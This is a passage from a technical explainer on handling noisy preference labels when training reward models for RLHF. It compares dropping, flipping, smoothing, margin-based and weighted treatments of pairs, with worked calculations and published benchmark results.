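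Reward models may share errors for similar reasons. Three of the six reward models that vote in PrefCleanBench are built on the same 27-billion-parameter Gemma model. Liu and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models on RewardBench shared a base model, directly or indirectly, or had very similar training data. If the six models' errors were as correlated as those of Kohli's judges, their votes would be equivalent to about two independent votes. Unanimous rejection of a label would then be much weaker evidence of a mistake than if all six votes were independent.

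Before flipping any labels, developers can check how often the judges are right when they reject one. They can draw a random sample of the rejected labels and have careful annotators judge those pairs without seeing the original label or the judges' verdict. A hundred pairs are enough to tell whether the judges are right about 60% of the time, which favors removing the pairs, or about 90%, which favors flipping them.

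## Experiments that weight or relabel pairs

Dropping a pair removes its entire effect on training, even when the evidence against its label is weak. A developer can instead keep every pair and adjust that effect by softening the label, multiplying the loss by a weight, or requiring a larger reward difference for some pairs than for others. Some newer reward models also predict how much people will disagree about a response.

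### Required margins and label smoothing

Meta's annotators graded each preference on a four-point scale, from "significantly better" to "negligibly better / unsure". In *Llama 2* (2023), Meta turned the grade into a required margin $g$, larger for stronger preferences:

$$-\log\sigma(m-g)$$

If the reward model scores the chosen response 0.8 above the rejected one ($m = 0.8$), the plain loss is 0.37 and its gradient with respect to $m$ has magnitude 0.31. Requiring a margin of 1 raises the loss to 0.80 and the gradient magnitude to 0.55.

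Required margins also distort the predicted probabilities. If two in three annotators prefer response A, ordinary training learns a reward difference of $\log 2=0.69$. If every label has a required margin of 1, the reward model learns a difference of 1.20 and predicts a 77% preference for A instead of 67%.

Meta found that required margins made its helpfulness reward model more accurate, especially on pairs whose responses clearly differed. The final model was right on 80.7% of "significantly better" pairs but 54.7% of pairs in the lowest grade.

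Label smoothing needs no grades. It treats every label as if it had the same small chance $\alpha$ of being wrong:

$$-(1-\alpha)\log\sigma(m)-\alpha\log\sigma(-m)$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the loss at a margin of 0.8 is 0.45, and its gradient with respect to the margin has magnitude 0.21. The loss is lowest at a margin of $\log 9=2.20$.

Smoothing keeps the reward model from becoming overconfident about single labels, but it doesn't correct wrong ones. If annotators flip 10% of labels at random, a true reward difference of 4 shrinks to 2.05. Smoothing those labels with $\alpha=0.1$ shrinks it further, to 1.44. To undo the flips, a developer has to include an error rate in the model of how annotators choose.

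### Preference strength from ten reward models

Smoothing treats every pair alike, whereas *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* chooses a treatment for each pair. The paper uses ten reward models trained on HH-RLHF, each with the data in a different random order, and defines a pair's preference strength as its average margin across the ten.

About a quarter of the training pairs had negative strength. On validation pairs, GPT-4 agreed with the original label on 95.6% of the 500 pairs with the highest strength, 54.4% of those near zero and 16.4% of the 500 with the lowest. In one pair near zero, both replies to a request for a running routine only ask what kind the user wants. In one of the pairs with the highest strength, the chosen reply refuses to give out a singer's home address and the rejected one offers it.

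The researchers then trained a separate reward model on each tenth of the data.

| Preference strength | Share of pairs | Reward model trained only on these pairs | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Lowest 20% | Worse than chance | Flip the label |
| Near zero | Next 20% | About chance | Smooth the label |
| Positive | Next 50% | Much better than chance | Keep, with a margin based on strength |
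| Highest | Top 10% | Good, but not the best | Soft labels and a margin |

Flipping the labels on the lowest 20% of pairs improved validation accuracy. This fits the arithmetic for filters, in which flipping beats removal if about 84% of the rejected labels are wrong. But the 84% figure comes from the most extreme pairs, so the lowest 20% as a whole probably has a larger share of correct labels.

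On the top tenth of pairs, the training loss quickly fell to zero while the validation loss rose. The researchers think the reward model was learning surface patterns. Soft labels helped considerably on these pairs, but a margin alone helped little.

The margin here is the preference strength itself, so it can be negative. The printed formula puts it outside the logarithm, presumably by mistake, since it would have no effect on training there. For a pair with a strength of $-5.86$, the push when the reward model scores both responses equally is 0.003 instead of the usual 0.5, so the adaptive margin almost removes the pair.

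Adding this margin also increases the differences between rewards. Suppose the ten models correctly estimate that A's reward is 1 above B's, without having seen this pair's label. The margin is then 1 if the label favors A and $-1$ if it favors B. Over many labels, the new reward model learns a difference of 2, the true difference plus the estimate. As with majority labels, a developer who adds this margin should retune $\beta$.

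### Vote shares as soft labels

If several annotators judged a pair, the share who chose response A can serve as the target probability. *A Survey on Progress in LLM Alignment* (2025) describes earlier work that used preference probabilities this way. As with any softened label, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals the target. The table shows the loss for a 2-to-1 vote in favour of A.

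| Reward difference | Predicted probability of A | Loss with soft label of 2/3 | Loss with majority label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 1.35 | 0.02 |

The soft label penalises a difference of 4 more heavily than a tie, whereas the majority label always rewards a larger difference.

Three votes give only a rough target for a single pair, but the targets are right on average, so a reward model trained on many similar pairs can learn the right probability.

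*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* compares the two kinds of label on several datasets. People provided the votes for three of them, and ten reward models provided the votes for PersonalLLM. The table shows RewardBench results for Llama models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. A lower Brier score is better.

| Training data and model size | Accuracy, soft | Accuracy, majority | Brier score, soft | Brier score, majority |
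|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref, 1B | 44.7% | 58.6% | 0.264 | 0.310 |
| HelpSteer2, 1B | 72.2% | 73.5% | 0.204 | 0.198 |
| HelpSteer3, 1B | 69.1% | 64.8% | 0.222 | 0.252 |
| PersonalLLM, 1B | 71.3% | 68.6% | 0.239 | 0.270 |
| MultiPref, 8B | 72.6% | 69.0% | 0.203 | 0.244 |
| HelpSteer2, 8B | 87.1% | 85.1% | 0.130 | 0.141 |

Soft labels gave a better Brier score in five of the six comparisons and higher accuracy in four. The first row is odd because its accuracy of 44.7% is below chance. On PPE-P, a second benchmark of human preferences, accuracy differed by at most one point.

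Soft labels also worked better under PPO, where the policy trained against majority labels soon got worse. The penalty coefficient was 0.02 throughout, so the larger rewards that majority labels produce may explain part of the difference.

Soft labels don't guarantee that a reward model will recognise contested pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that training on every annotator's label, which is nearly the same as using soft labels, didn't teach the model to recognise them.

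### Scaling the loss or adding a margin

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues asked annotators to grade each preference as slightly better (1), better (2) or much better (3). They compared the plain loss with two ways of using the grade $g$:

$$\text{margin: } -\log\sigma(m-g)\qquad\qquad \text{scaled: } -g\log\sigma(m)$$

Scaling a pair's loss by 3 has the same effect as including the pair three times. The table shows how strongly a pair graded "much better" affects training under each loss.

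| Current margin | Plain | Required margin of 3 | Scaled by 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.02 | 0.27 | 0.05 |

At first, the gradients of the margin and scaled losses are almost equal in size. Once the score difference reaches 4, the scaled loss's gradient is nearly zero, while the margin loss's gradient is still five times as large. Scaling therefore determines which pairs affect training most, while a required margin also determines how far apart the scores should be. If two in three annotators prefer response A and all give the same grade, a reward model trained with the scaled loss still learns the correct score difference of 0.69.

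Wang and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct with each loss, starting either from the language model or from a reward model that already predicted helpfulness ratings. The table gives RewardBench scores.

| Loss | From the language model | From the helpfulness model |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 91.5 | 92.7 |
| Margin | 91.5 | 93.0 |
| Scaled | 92.7 | 93.7 |

The scaled loss did best from both starting points. With 2,985 test tasks, each score has a standard error of about half a point, so the lead of 0.7 to 1.2 points is suggestive but not conclusive.

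Wang and colleagues had already removed most of the doubtful pairs, so this experiment did not test weighting on them. They averaged the three most similar grades for each pair, dropped the 10% of pairs where those three grades were still far apart, and dropped another 22% whose average rounded to zero. Two slight preferences for one response and one for the other average to a third of a point, so the rounding rule discards a 2-to-1 vote that a soft label would have kept. The cleaning raised weighted kappa from 0.489 to 0.878, but selecting the most similar grades would raise agreement even if annotators had graded at random.

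Separate ratings of each response also can't simply replace grades for comparisons. When two responses had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases.

### Asking which preference is stronger

People may use a grading scale inconsistently. Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, ask a simpler question: given two preference pairs, which preference is stronger? The weaker pair's current margin then becomes the required margin for the stronger pair:

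$$-\log\sigma(m_{\text{strong}}-m_{\text{weak}})$$

The method trains the policy only on the stronger pair, since the loss could otherwise fall by reversing the weaker preference. If the two margins are 0.8 and 0.5, the gradient weight on the stronger pair is 0.43, compared with 0.31 under plain DPO. To keep training stable, the researchers limit the required margin to a fixed range and compute it with a slowly updated copy of the policy.

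One experiment trained Llama-3.2-3B on UltraFeedback, using differences in the dataset's ratings to decide which of two pairs had the stronger preference. It matched pairs either at random or so that every pair was the stronger one equally often. Random matching also weights the pairs. The model trains on a pair with a stronger preference than 90% of the others in 90% of that pair's comparisons, and almost never trains on a pair near the bottom.

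| DPO loss | Accuracy on test pairs | Win rate against plain DPO | Length-controlled win rate, AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 71.2% | – | 11.7% |
| Fixed margin of 1 | 71.2% | 54.9% | 11.7% |
| Margin from ratings | 71.9% | 61.3% | 12.4% |
| Scaled by ratings | 72.1% | 53.7% | 11.0% |
| Learned margin, random matching | 71.1% | 62.4% | 14.2% |
| Learned margin, equal turns | 80.0% | 57.8% | 12.3% |

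With equal turns, accuracy rose by almost 9 points over plain DPO. The stronger-or-weaker judgements probably didn't cause the gain, because accuracy rose slightly further when Chittepu and colleagues replaced them with random ones. But the random judgements lowered win rates under both kinds of matching, so the original judgements did help the policy write better responses.

The scaled loss had a much lower win rate than the margin loss, although it came first in HelpSteer2-Preference. The results are compatible because HelpSteer2-Preference measured accuracy, and the scaled loss was slightly ahead on accuracy here too. A required margin makes the policy separate the two responses further, much as a lower $\beta$ would, which may explain part of the margin loss's higher win rate. Plain DPO at several values of $\beta$ would be a fairer baseline.

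In a more realistic test, GPT-4.1 judged which preference was stronger, using a sample of 5,000 pairs. Random matching won 62.2% of comparisons against plain DPO, margins from ratings won 56.9%, and the scaled loss won 50.7%.

### Predicting disagreement as well as quality

Bradley-Terry can represent a divided pair only by giving its responses similar scores. A Gaussian reward model instead predicts a mean reward $r$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each response, so that

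$$P(\text{A preferred})=\Phi\left(\frac{r_A-r_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2+s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A's mean is 1 above B's, this probability is 0.92 when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 0.68 when both are 1.5.

Comparisons alone don't determine these values, because doubling every mean and every standard deviation leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The variance-aware method therefore adds two labels per response, called anchors, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold $\tau_1$ and a high threshold $\tau_2$. Let $z_1$ and $z_2$ be the normal scores of the probabilities of exceeding each threshold. Then

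$$s=\frac{\tau_2-\tau_1}{z_1-z_2},\qquad r=\tau_1+s\,z_1$$

Suppose the thresholds are $-1$ and 1, and the probabilities of exceeding them are 84% and 31%. The normal scores are 1 and $-0.5$, which gives a standard deviation of 1.33 and a mean of 0.33.

For the 8-billion-parameter model trained on MultiPref, RewardBench accuracy was 72.6% for Bradley-Terry with soft labels, 78.3% for the Gaussian model without anchors, and 80.7% to 83.1% for the Gaussian model with anchors. On HelpSteer2, the anchors made almost no difference.

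The anchors came from a strong public reward model or from DeepSeek-V4 judges, not from people. Part of the gain may therefore come from copying a better judge, and no Bradley-Terry model was trained on the same extra labels for comparison. The predicted spread may also reflect uncertainty about the judge's score more than disagreement among people.

The spread was still useful in best-of-N selection, where ranking responses by a low quantile of their predicted reward worked better than ranking by a higher one. At the 10th percentile, a response with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.5 scores 0.08, while one with a mean of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5 scores 0.86. Ranking by a low quantile therefore places a response that is reliably good above one that may be excellent or poor.

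*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the normal distribution with probabilities for a fixed set of ratings. The chosen response wins if its rating is higher:

$$P(\text{chosen wins})=\sum_{s} p_c(s)\sum_{t<s}p_r(t)$$

If the chosen response is rated 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the rejected one with probabilities 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, the chosen one gets the higher rating with probability $0.3\times0.3+0.6\times0.8=0.57$. The loss is $-\ln 0.57\approx0.56$.

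Equal ratings don't count as a win, so the loss treats evenly divided pairs oddly. If both responses are certain to get a 2, the probability that either wins is zero and the loss is infinite. The loss over both labels is lowest when one response always gets a 2 and the other is equally likely to get a 1 or a 3. The second response could be one that people either love or hate, but the pair's labels don't show which of the two it is. Optional labels of "good", "normal" or "bad" for each response help identify it.

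The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5 on three benchmarks, and 68.9 with the optional labels. An earlier 27-billion-parameter Bradley-Terry model averaged 64.3, but it had a different base model, so the loss function may not explain the gap. The optional labels lowered RewardBench scores for all four model sizes.

### Weights that remove a known bias

None of these methods corrects a bias that annotators share. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) compute a weight for every training pair to reduce a reward model's preference for long and heavily formatted responses. They measure this bias with the benchmark RM-Bench, which has three difficulty levels. On Easy pairs the correct response is longer or more formatted, on Normal pairs the styles match, and on Hard pairs the wrong response is longer or more formatted.

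1. Train a reward model on all the pairs.
2. Sample many slightly different versions of it by continuing training with added noise.
3. Measure how each training pair's loss varies with the loss on each RM-Bench level. If the versions that fit a pair better do worse on Hard, giving that pair more weight would probably strengthen the bias.
4. Choose a target, such as a higher loss on Easy and a lower one on Hard. Solve for the smallest change in weights that should achieve it.
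5. Retrain with those weights.

The weight of pair $j$ is $1+\alpha s_j$, where $s_j$ comes from step 4 and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention. With $\alpha=250$, a pair with $s_j=-0.002$ gets a weight of 0.5. A pair with $s_j=-0.006$ gets a weight of $-0.5$, and the researchers then swap its label and use a weight of 0.5.

Swapping a pair's label has a different effect from giving the pair a negative weight. At a margin of 2, a weight of $-0.5$ pushes the margin down with a strength of 0.06, while swapping the label pushes it down with a strength of 0.44. In the main experiment, only 5.3% of the 74,508 pairs had negative weights.

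The table shows accuracy for Gemma 2 9B, averaged over five runs. The broad target has one goal for each difficulty level, and the detailed target has separate goals for five subject areas.

| Weights | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All equal | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Broad target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Detailed target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

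With the broad target, the gain on Hard almost exactly equaled the loss on Easy. A weaker style bias should have this effect, since the bias leads to the right answer on Easy pairs. The researchers used RM-Bench both to define the target and to measure success, and they used RewardBench 2 to help choose the settings, so neither benchmark is an independent test. They also didn't train a policy.

Under the broad target, accuracy fell from 96.3% to 52.2% on Easy pairs where the user's question sounds dangerous but is harmless. The researchers could look for the cause in the weights, and they suspected 2,112 training pairs in which the rejected response was a refusal less than half as long as the chosen answer. These pairs had an average weight of only 0.27. Resetting their weights to 1 removed about two thirds of the drop and kept the gain on Hard pairs.

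Measuring the pairs' effects took about 2,000 hours on high-end GPUs. The same weights raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points for Gemma 2 2B and 13.6 for Gemma 2 27B, but by only 2.8 for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer could therefore compute weights on a small model and reuse them for other models in the same family.

### Weighting compared with dropping

Most preference datasets have one ungraded label per pair, which is too little for many of these methods.

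| Method | What it needs beyond one label per pair |
|---|---|
| Label smoothing | An assumed error rate |
| Preference strength | Several extra reward models |
| Required margin or scaled loss | A grade for each preference |
| Soft labels | Several annotators per pair |
| Learned margins | Judgements of which of two preferences is stronger |
| Mean and variance | Two quality labels per response, and ideally several votes per pair |
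| Ordinal ratings | Nothing, though quality labels help |
| Bias-correcting weights | A benchmark on which the bias and the right answer conflict |

None of these experiments compares weighting doubtful pairs with dropping them from the same dataset. Nie and colleagues at Meta came closest. They found that training on all three annotators' labels, which is equivalent to using soft labels, gave about the same accuracy as training only on unanimous pairs.

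A simple calculation suggests that, for close pairs with random errors, the best weight for a label with error rate $f$ is proportional to $1-2f$. A label that is as likely to be wrong as right gets no weight, and one that is usually wrong gets a negative weight, which means flipping it. If half of 100,000 labels have a 5% error rate and the other half have a 30% error rate, their weights should be in the ratio 0.9 to 0.4.

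| Treatment | Equivalent clean labels |
|---|---|
| Keep all at equal weight | 42,250 |
| Drop the noisier half | 40,500 |
| Give the noisier half 0.44 times the weight of the rest | 48,500 |

Weighting improves on the better alternative here by as much as 15% more labels would, but the developer has to know which half is noisier. Weights that a model infers during training are much less precise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) tested such weights after flipping 20% of labels at random. After the first pass over the data, the flipped pairs' average weight was only 16.9% lower than the clean pairs' average, which reduced the flipped pairs' share of the total weight from 20% to about 17%. Dropping the lowest-weighted fifth of pairs would have discarded mainly correct labels.

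Inferred weights also become less reliable as errors become more common. In *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026), a small network learned a weight for each pair. The weights of clean and flipped pairs differed clearly when 20% or 30% of labels were wrong, but overlapped more at 40%.

A developer can also combine dropping and weighting. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) describes a method for learning a cultural minority's preferences. The method drops the pairs on which a general reward model agrees with the minority's label and weights the rest by that model's scores. The remaining pairs show how the minority's preferences differ, whereas most filters treat such disagreement as a sign of error.
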